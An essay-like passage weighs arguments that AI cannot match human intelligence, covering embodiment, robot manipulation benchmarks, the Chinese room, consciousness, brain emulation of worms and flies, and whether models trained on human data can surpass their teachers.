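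The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers "intelligence is all in the brain" one of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as an example, and comments: "No body needed!" Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who expect human-level AI once computers match the brain's capacity assume that intelligence can be separated from the body.
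2. In people, thinking is closely tied to perceiving, moving and feeling.
3. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that intelligence could exist without these ties.
4. So the expectation rests on an unsupported assumption.

Mitchell supports the second premise with research on "embodied cognition". The brain systems people use to think are richly connected to those for sensing and movement. People also use physical metaphors for abstract things, as when they "grasp" an idea. Mitchell thinks emotions, desires and a sense of self belong to the same integrated system, and says it is not at all clear that anyone could separate them from intelligence.

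That is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, but not to predict that machines will fail. Her evidence describes how people think, and other intelligent systems might work differently. The connections between thought and movement are also inside the brain, so a brain emulation would include them. Chalmers also allows time for simulating the body. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which might have to perform some of the body's functions.

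In 2002 Arnulf von Gontard and colleagues tested children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles so badly that many of them never walk. Their intelligence scores were in the normal range, which suggests that a mind can develop normally with very little movement. These children still see, hear, and feel hunger and pain, so the study doesn't show that a mind needs no body.

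### Conversation and driving

In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that are easy for people but hardest for machines. Language models now converse fluently without a body. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, the best models match or exceed people on PhD-level science questions. Conversation had seemed to require a human sense of what is relevant, which according to Dreyfus comes partly from the body, but models evidently learned enough of that sense from text to converse.

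Driving was one of Dreyfus's own examples of skilled coping, and Mitchell's paper opens with failed predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that self-driving cars are now widely deployed. They still operate only in certain areas, and people sometimes monitor them. A car has a front and a back and moves forwards more easily than backwards, two features that Dreyfus said networks lack. But it has no hands, no hunger and presumably no fear of crashing. Driving therefore requires a body of some sort, but not one that is alive or shaped like a person's.

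### Robots and unfamiliar objects

Manual work is a harder test. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten "policies" on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls, hanging up mugs and capping a pen. A policy is a program that turns camera images into robot movements. They used three models of two-armed robot and kept the lighting, cameras and starting positions the same for every policy. Each policy had ten attempts at each task.

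The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. It stacked the bowls six times out of ten but never plugged in a charger or hung up the mugs. People steering the same arms by remote control succeeded every time. The arms are evidently good enough, so most of the problem must be in the programs that control them.

The people were not typical, since each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations used for training. Chen and colleagues also did not test anything from Google or Figure, two leading developers. The result doesn't refute Dreyfus, who could say that the operators succeeded because they had spent their lives in human bodies.

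Chen and colleagues ran 42 further tasks in simulation, where the best policy averaged 8.8% and human experts 76%. On the tasks designed to test generalisation, they also changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects. These changes cut the same policy's score, which gives credit for partial progress, from 22 out of 100 to less than 2.

Household tasks show a similar contrast. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports a best result of 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities. The best method reached 89.4% on RLBench, where tasks are simpler and more controlled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, but BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, and robots in real kitchens might do better or worse.

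Rivière and Denain found that robots do well when the objects hardly vary. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. Robots have also folded mixed laundry and tidied bedrooms with some success in trials. But no robot has cooked a complete pasta dish or assembled a piece of IKEA furniture by itself. Most robots are three to ten times slower than people, though this matters little if the owner is out. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining.

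Robots could transfer skills poorly because they lack a faculty or because they lack data. Practice with some objects helps them a good deal with others, which would not happen if they lacked the faculty altogether. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes. Rivière and Denain report that in new homes it tidied almost as well as a version trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try.

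Other evaluations also find some transfer, though it is weak. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve policies for humanoid robots. The policy that did best on new tasks completed 25.2% of them, and 80.2% of the tasks it had trained on. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy whose score in simulation fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in training.

Better software can improve a robot's performance even if its body stays the same. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) compares robot programs before and after revision on 32 simulated tasks. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86.4%, and at fastening screws from 9.1% to 81.8%. Success at inserting a key reached only 18.2%, and at storing a laptop and headphones it stayed at zero. The programs received depth measurements from the simulator, which were probably more accurate than a real camera's would be.

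The gap seems to be due more to missing data and immature software than to the lack of a faculty that only living bodies can have. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody has a comparable record of what hands do. But more data may not be enough. A robot that needs hours of demonstrations for each new lock lacks something a child has, even if it is only a better way of learning.

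### Searle and Block on doing and experiencing

A machine could have a suitable body and still feel nothing. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he follows the rules for matching shapes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he has run the program and still doesn't understand the questions.

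Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man inside does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, much as Dreyfus recommends. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols to match. Philosophers still disagree about the case.

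Whoever is right, the argument is not evidence that machines perform worse than people, because one of its premises is that a machine's answers are just as good.

Ned Block, another philosopher, used similar examples. In 1978 he imagined the people of China exchanging radio signals to do the work of a brain's neurons, and doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything. In 1981 he described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of limited length. It would talk like a person by looking up its replies, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

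Nobody could build Block's second machine. If a tester can make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 40 turns, the machine has to cover 10¹²⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that converses well in practice has to do something more sophisticated than look up replies, but doing so need not involve conscious experience.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues criticise claims about Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without this training could predict them about as well on one well-known task. They also argue that matching people's behaviour is no evidence that a model uses the same internal process. This fits Rapaport's point that a machine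 could get the same results as people by a different method.

### Seth on living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. The same computer program can run on different chips, but Seth thinks brains have no such separation between software and hardware, because a neuron's signalling is bound up with the chemistry that keeps it alive. He also thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and temperature, and that feelings arise from this. On this view, a simulated brain would not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet.

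One standard objection is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that send exactly the same signals. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say when their experience would stop. Seth doubts that any nonliving device could replace a neuron so exactly.

He doesn't claim to have proved his view, and he allows that more lifelike machines might be conscious. He also separates consciousness from intelligence, and thinks people expect the two to go together mainly because they do in humans. On his account, machines could become far more intelligent than people without experiencing anything.

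### Does any task require consciousness?

Searle, Block and Seth give reasons to think that computers lack conscious experience. This would limit how well AI can perform only if there were some task that only a conscious system could do well, and none of their reasons supports that further claim.

Some support comes from experiments on people. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone and blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection, but when a short gap separated the two, only people who had noticed the connection learned. Psychologists dispute how general this result is. Even if it always holds for people, the task itself doesn't require awareness, because a simple program can learn to respond after a gap by storing the fact that the tone has sounded.

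Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess where an object is far better than chance. This condition, called blindsight, shows that some visual tasks don't need conscious sight. But these patients do much worse than people with normal sight, and they seldom use the information unless asked to guess. The lost brain tissue may explain their poorer performance by itself, although a defender of the premise could take it as a sign that conscious experience improves performance.

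The premise also faces a more general objection. If experience affects what people do, it must affect which neurons fire and when. A machine that reproduced that effect, by whatever means, would get the same benefit. The premise could still be true if no computation could reproduce the effect, as Penrose believes, but that would need a separate argument.

A few jobs seem to require consciousness by definition. Someone who is dying may want the company of a person who shares their sadness, and a machine that felt nothing could not provide this however well it spoke. That would be a real loss to the patient, but an observer who measured only the machine's behaviour would not detect the loss. There is little evidence that consciousness is necessary for tasks that can be judged by their results.

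### Griffiths on human limits

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths asks which human abilities exist because people are limited. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he names three limits. People have only one lifetime in which to learn, the computing power that fits in a skull, and slow ways of communicating, such as speech.

Griffiths thinks each limit helps explain something distinctive about human intelligence. Life is short, so people have to learn from few examples. Their computing power is small, so they have to break problems into parts and choose which ones deserve attention. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people rely on language, teaching and culture to pass on what they know.

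Machines need not share these limits. For example, a developer can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. So Griffiths expects machines to have a different kind of intelligence, which may not be comparable with ours on a single scale. Machines won't necessarily be better at everything, though. A system that has always had plenty of data may never have had to learn well from a little.

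That may be part of the trouble with robots. Text is abundant, but every hour of practice with real objects takes an hour of some robot's time, so robots face a limit much like the human one without the human ability to learn quickly. They do have an advantage over people because their owners can pool what they learn. If a thousand robots practise for a year, each can start the next year with a thousand years of experience.

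## Whether people must understand the brain to match it

Even if machines turn out to have a different kind of intelligence from ours, as Griffiths expects, people still have to build the first of them. Some sceptics think people know too little about the brain to manage it. Their argument is short:

1. To build a machine that matches the human brain, people must understand how the brain works.
2. People will never understand how the brain works, or not for a very long time.
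3. So people will never build such a machine, or not for a very long time.

With "never", the conclusion is a bound. With "not for a very long time", it is only a delay.

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing everything about the brain, including why it is conscious, the second premise is plausible but the first is not, because engineers could presumably build a machine that diagnoses diseases without knowing that much. If it means knowing some procedure that produces human abilities, the first premise is almost true by definition, but the sceptic then has to show that people cannot find such a procedure.

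### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths about the mind are permanently out of human reach. He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it there. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, compares people in this position to an armadillo trying to learn mathematics. McGinn set out his reasoning in 1989:

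1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could discover this property only by looking inward or by studying the brain.
3. Looking inward reveals experiences, but not how the brain produces them.
4. Studying the brain reveals physical events. Scientists can explain these by other physical events, so they will never have a reason to introduce the property.
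5. So people will never grasp it.

The fourth step is disputable because scientists might look for a property that explains both the physical events and what people report about their experiences. But even if McGinn is right, his argument is about consciousness, not ability. A person's ability to prove a theorem or plan a route shows in their speech and movement, which are physical events. McGinn's fourth step implies that scientists can explain those events without the hidden property. He also remarks that the solution is written in our genes. Genes direct the growth of conscious brains without anybody understanding how, so closure would not show that such a brain is impossible to make.

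The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a mind can never explain itself completely, because explaining something means classifying it, and whatever does the classifying must be more complex than the thing it classifies. He allowed that people might still grasp the principle on which minds work, and an engineer may need only that principle. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and fits into less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion synapses one by one. So a recipe for a brain can be much shorter than a description of one, although this recipe works only inside a living cell, and the brain then needs years of experience.

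Humphries doubts for more general reasons that neuroscience will ever be complete. That would require a finite amount to know about the brain, and scientists would have to be able to discover all of it and comprehend it. If each of these three conditions has a 79% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three is 49%. Physics may limit what scientists can discover. For example, using light to record most of the neurons in a living human brain might heat the tissue enough to change the activity being recorded. But Humphries is talking about complete understanding, and he thinks good predictions would be enough to treat brain disorders. He adds that AI researchers have become far better at predicting things than at understanding them.

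### Turing's Wager

In 1950 Alan Turing considered the objection that people cannot be machines because nobody has found the rules that govern their behaviour. He answered that rules can exist without anyone being able to find them. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that turned any sixteen-digit number into another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict new ones. He doubted that even a thousand years of observation would be enough.

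Turing meant his example as a defence of thinking machines, but later writers turned it into an argument about neuroscience, now known as Turing's Wager. The argument is that if nobody can work out a tiny program from its behaviour, nobody will work out a mathematical model of the brain in any reasonable time.

Turing's example is convincing within limits. At two seconds a reply, trying every sixteen-digit number would take about 600 million years. But his challenge allows the investigator to see only the questions and the answers. Someone who could read the computer's memory would have the whole program, and neuroscientists can look inside brains. Human behaviour is also less scrambled than the replies of a program written to be unpredictable, which was Guerzhoy's point about hash functions. And a machine can match people's abilities without predicting anyone exactly.

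### Charlesworth's theorem

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth has tried to prove that people could not fully comprehend a program that simulated them. Unlike Lucas's argument, the theorem in Charlesworth (2019), *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, applies to reasoners who make mistakes. He represents a person, a group or a machine purely by the first answer it gives to each question. For any such "agent", at least one of these is true:

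- No computer program can accurately reproduce the agent's answers.
- There is a specific question, about whether a certain program ever stops running, that the agent cannot answer correctly.

If a program M reproduces the agent's answers, anyone who has M can construct the question. They write a second program, D, which uses M to find out how the agent would answer "Does D ever stop?" D then runs forever if the answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever, so either answer is wrong. If no answer comes, D waits forever and the agent has failed to answer. This method comes from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop.

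To connect this with understanding, Charlesworth borrows a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people really understand something only when they can express it as an algorithm. Charlesworth concludes that no finite group of people could master an understanding of software that accurately simulated the group. The same would hold for an AI system and a simulation of itself. (Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, had discussed a related theorem, which does require the agent to be correct to a limited extent.)

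The mathematics is sound, but "understanding" is a misleading name for what the agent lacks. If you ask a friend, "Will your answer to this question be no?", neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, even though your friend understands the question. The agent fails on D for much the same reason, because D's behaviour depends on the agent's own answer. A different group of people could answer correctly. The agent can fail on that one question and still know what every line of M does and be able to improve it.

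The theorem also doesn't rule out building M. Charlesworth says his conclusion holds however people obtained the software, and he notes that developers often use machine learning because they don't know how people do the task. So the theorem is compatible with people having an accurate simulation of themselves that they don't fully comprehend in his sense.

### Deutsch on universal explanation

David Deutsch, the physicist behind the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, argues the opposite of McGinn's view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. People can use paper and computers to work with explanations too long for one person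 to hold in mind. He thinks that claiming something can be explained but never understood by people is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

If Deutsch is right, people can understand the brain. Deutsch's view also implies that a machine that could create explanations would be another universal explainer, so it could not understand anything that people cannot. It could still outperform people by thinking faster and remembering more.

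*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes two objections to Deutsch's view. The first is that people could never discover an idea they are unable to think of, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that no such ideas exist. The second is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out a long procedure step by step without understanding what it achieves, like Searle in his room of Chinese characters. Someone might even build a perfect simulation of a brain and still not understand it. The second objection is a problem for Deutsch, but a bigger one for the sceptic, because it describes people building something they don't understand.

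Deutsch also thinks explanation never ends, because each good explanation raises the question of why its details are as they are. Humphries sees this as a reason to doubt that neuroscience will ever be finished. But the Earth's tilt explains the seasons well enough for farmers, even if they don't know why the Earth is tilted.

Deutsch agrees with the sceptics on the first premise. In a 2012 essay, he compared hoping to create a general intelligence without first understanding how it works to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if builders make them tall enough. He rejects the argument's conclusion only because he expects people to gain that understanding.

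### A chip as a test of neuroscience

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much the usual methods of neuroscience reveal by trying them on a device engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation good enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of any brain.

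They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage, and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors do only small general jobs, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

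Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A search for a few patterns underlying all the activity picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording recognised these only because they already knew what to look for. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is the account engineering students learn.

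Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely, because a brain differs from a processor in many ways. They also could study only the start of each game, and experiments that isolated a single operation might have taught them more. But most of the differences between a brain and the chip should have made the chip easier to understand, since the chip has one type of transistor and no randomness.

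The result supports the second premise, at least for the near future, and counts against the first. Before Jonas and Kording began, the simulation already ran the games perfectly, using only the wiring map and the way a single transistor responds to its inputs. Someone who knew only these two things about the chip could have built a working copy. (The copy also gets around Turing's Wager, since the team that made it looked inside the chip.) Brain emulation would likewise require a good understanding of the brain's parts, but not of how they add up to a mind.

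### The worm, the fly and the mouse

Nobody has fully simulated the worm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between those neurons, or connectome, in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but scientists do not yet understand the parts of even this very small nervous system well enough to turn the map into a full simulation.

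Worm brain simulations are held back by a lack of data about the neurons rather than by computing power. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. But a connectome shows only which neurons connect, not how each one responds. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one by one and watched the others. They found that signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) states that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms. The best recordings cover only about half of the neurons, partly because the worm keeps moving. The most complete model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in detail and makes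 a virtual worm zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

Fruit flies have far more neurons, but scientists have made faster progress with them. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model with simple integrate-and-fire neurons. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies use in feeding. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and that the model cannot fly, learn or court a mate. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025.

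In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, announced that it had connected this kind of model to a simulated fly body that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) calls the result a biological brain running on silicon, but also reports that only a few of the model's neurons drive the body: two steer, one sets the forward speed and one extends the mouthparts. The detailed movements of the six legs must therefore come from outside the brain model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon had released only the code for the brain model, which dates from 2024, and not the new link to the body.

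A simulated animal's realistic walk is weak evidence that its simulated brain is faithful to the real one. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a simulated fly body controlled through a worm's connectome. The researchers trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found a similar problem in popular demonstrations of fly connectomes playing video games. The maker of one demonstration admitted that the system had learned a single music track and could not play others.

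Tuthill regards the sphinx as a warning to neuroscientists, because they can learn nothing about worms or flies from it. It is still a success for someone who only wants a machine that walks. The researchers made it walk without knowing how a fly's nervous system produces walking.

### The cost of larger brains

The table shows how much of each nervous system scientists had mapped by 2025. The last column gives the State of Brain Emulation Report's rough minimum costs for an emulation project (*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, 2025).

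| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Cost of an emulation project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All, in several animals | $10 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (brain) | Whole brain | $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, under 0.0001% of the brain | $10 billion |

The mouse figure is the most disputed, because estimates for the map alone have varied so much. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected imaging to cost $200–300 million and human checking of the traced neurons another $7–21 billion, with the whole job taking up to 17 years. He now thinks it could be done in five years for $100 million, because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, label neurons in different colours and leave much of the checking to AI. His estimate comes to about $1.40 a neuron, while recent zebrafish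 projects cost roughly $100 a neuron, so it depends on several new methods working as well on a whole brain as they have in trials. The human figure also looks low, since mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion even at $1 a neuron.

A map would not be enough without measurements of what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep anyone from recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Nobody knows yet which details matter, or whether a model can leave out hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

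Researchers can already simulate a network the size of a human brain if they guess the details. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, several times fewer than a real neuron has. The simulation shows that the hardware is nearly adequate, but it could not have thought like a person because its wiring was guessed.

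Forecasts in this field have been wrong before. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* now suggests it will take a few decades, and Schons agrees. That is sooner than the centuries Chalmers allows for, but still a long way off. The second premise is therefore reasonable if it means that people will not understand the brain soon, but there is little support for the claim that they never will.

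### Abilities that nobody designed

Evolution is an obvious counterexample to the first premise. Mutations changed animals at random, the animals that coped best left the most offspring, and this eventually produced human brains without anyone understanding them.

People can use the same method. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. A computer started with random settings for the chip, tested them, and repeatedly combined and altered the ones that worked best. After a few thousand generations the chip could do the task, but Thompson could not fully explain how. Some of the chip's cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them.

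Training a neural network is more efficient than evolution, because the slope of the loss shows which way to change each weight, whereas mutations are not directed towards improvement. Training can also produce abilities that nobody specified. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not given the network this information. Training produced the unit because tracking this helped the network predict the next character.

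Developers still have to choose the network's architecture (its kinds of unit and how they connect), the training data, the loss function and the rule for changing the weights, and they need a way to test the result. This mostly requires understanding how machines learn and what would count as success. Neuroscience has sometimes helped. The first networks to recognise photographs well owe part of their design to experiments on the visual cortex of cats, but the engineers borrowed only a rough idea and worked without a complete account of vision.

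How much more people need to understand may depend on whether intelligence has a compact theory, as gravity does. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", joked that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár quote this to illustrate the view that such a theory exists. McCarthy (2004) was confident that people would find one, since scientists have solved many other hard problems. Like Deutsch, he expected people to understand intelligence before building AI that matches it.

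Developers built language models that converse fluently without a theory of how people converse, and they still cannot fully explain how the models do it. So people did not have to understand conversation before building machines capable of it. A sceptic who thinks understanding must come first for other abilities has to say which ones.

### What an undirected search might miss

A defender of the premise could argue that training may produce many abilities but miss an important one, because a search guided by a score finds only what improves that score. Thompson tested his circuits on one chip at roughly one temperature, and the winning circuit worked poorly when the temperature changed much. An engineer who understood how the circuit worked would have known to guard against that.

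Searches of this kind also proceed by small improvements, so they may never reach an ability that is useless until it is complete. No animal has evolved a radio, perhaps because an incomplete one would give no benefit.

Something similar happened in AI. Early recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, were bad at connecting events far apart in the sequence. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter worked out why. Training sends an error signal back through the sequence, and this signal usually shrinks at every step. If it halves each time, less than a millionth of it is left after 20 steps, so the network learns almost nothing from distant events. More training would hardly have helped. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design whose units could carry the signal back without shrinking it, and networks of this type later did well at speech recognition and translation.

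In that case researchers did use understanding to add an ability that the search had missed. But they used an understanding of networks, which are far easier to examine and alter than brains. They also knew that something was missing, because the networks kept failing at tasks with long gaps. If a missing faculty affects performance, it will usually show up as failures, and developers can then try other data, another score or another design.

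A missing faculty would be harder to notice if it mattered only in rare situations or if nobody knew how to test for it. Developers might also see failures without knowing how to fix them. Robots that need long retraining for each new object could be an example. A good theory of how children learn to handle objects might save engineers years of trial and error, but neuroscientists do not have one yet.

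Evolution produced every human faculty with no understanding of the brain, so in principle an undirected search could find any of them. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and may have needed luck, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out. Ignorance of the brain could therefore make a particular faculty very hard to find. That practical limit would weaken as researchers learned more about how the faculty works in people, or found another way for machines to do the same work.

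## Whether machines taught by people can surpass them

A designer can train a network without understanding its abilities, but the network needs something to learn from, which has mostly been people's work. It may therefore seem that the network can never do better work than those people did.

### Can a machine outplay its designer?

The worry that machines cannot surpass the people who teach them is older than machine learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A calculator fits her description, yet it does arithmetic faster and more accurately than its designer. Chess is a harder case because the designer of a chess program has no rule that gives the right move.

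In an article excerpted in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon said that a chess program might well defeat its designer. The designer knows the program's strategy and could follow it further ahead by hand, but each move would take weeks. Shannon's machine would therefore win by applying the strategy he had given it faster and without losing patience.

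In "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could win by finding a better strategy than its designer's. The machine could vary its play at random, keep whatever wins and drop the rest, much as natural selection does. The designer would only have to supply a way to tell success from failure. A commentary published with a later paper, Ashby (1956), applies this to intelligence in general. It argues that producing possible answers is easy but selecting the right one is hard, so a machine that selects better than its designer can be more intelligent.

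A machine can outdo its maker at a task the maker does not fully understand. In 1959, for example, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that his draughts program could learn to beat him after eight or ten hours of practice. Samuel had supplied the features of a position that might matter, but the program learned how much weight to give each one.

### The imitation ceiling

Samuel's program had information about whether it had won. A learner trained only to copy its teachers has no such information, and the supposed limit on such learners is called the imitation ceiling. The argument for this ceiling assumes that the learner imitates its teachers perfectly, whereas according to the Ingenia theorem, imitating people is too hard.

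Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the ceiling as a theorem. They imagine k experts and a long series of questions, each answered by an expert picked at random. The learner has unlimited data and ends up reproducing the mixture exactly:

f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and f̄ is the learner. Because the learner answers like a randomly chosen expert, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, a learner that imitates them perfectly has an expected score of 70%.

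The theorem assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question. This isn't true of the text that language models learn from, because chemists write most of the chemistry and lawyers write most of the law. Suppose a chemist and a lawyer each score 90% in their own subject and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, each scores 60%, while a model that answers chemistry questions like the chemist and legal questions like the lawyer scores 90%. The model surpasses both experts overall but only matches each of them in their own subject.

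### Averaging out errors

A learner can also do better than its teachers on a single subject if it combines their answers. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

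Voting can correct mistakes that judges make individually, but not mistakes that most of them share. If the three judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone, and adding more judges like them doesn't help. Voting makes results worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

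A language model can produce the same effect as a vote of this sort. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability it assigned, while near 0 it always picks the most likely one. Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in some position and the others would scatter among several bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0.

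Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. (On such scales, a player rated 1000 would score about 5% against one rated 1500.) They then had each model play 300 games against a standard chess program.

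At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random slips. They also found that, in positions common enough to compare, the stronger group's moves varied less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel.

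Averaging can make a machine better than its teachers, but the gain seems to stop well below expert level, at least in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only that averaging can remove errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

### Learning from outcomes

Ashby's method goes further because the machine learns from its own results instead of from a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a machine attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. It knew only the rules, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

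DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network predicted people's moves better, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day of training. Evidently, a Go program does not surpass people by imitating them more accurately.

Go is an unusually convenient task because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. Developers now do something similar with language models. After a model has learned to predict text, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this gives models new abilities.

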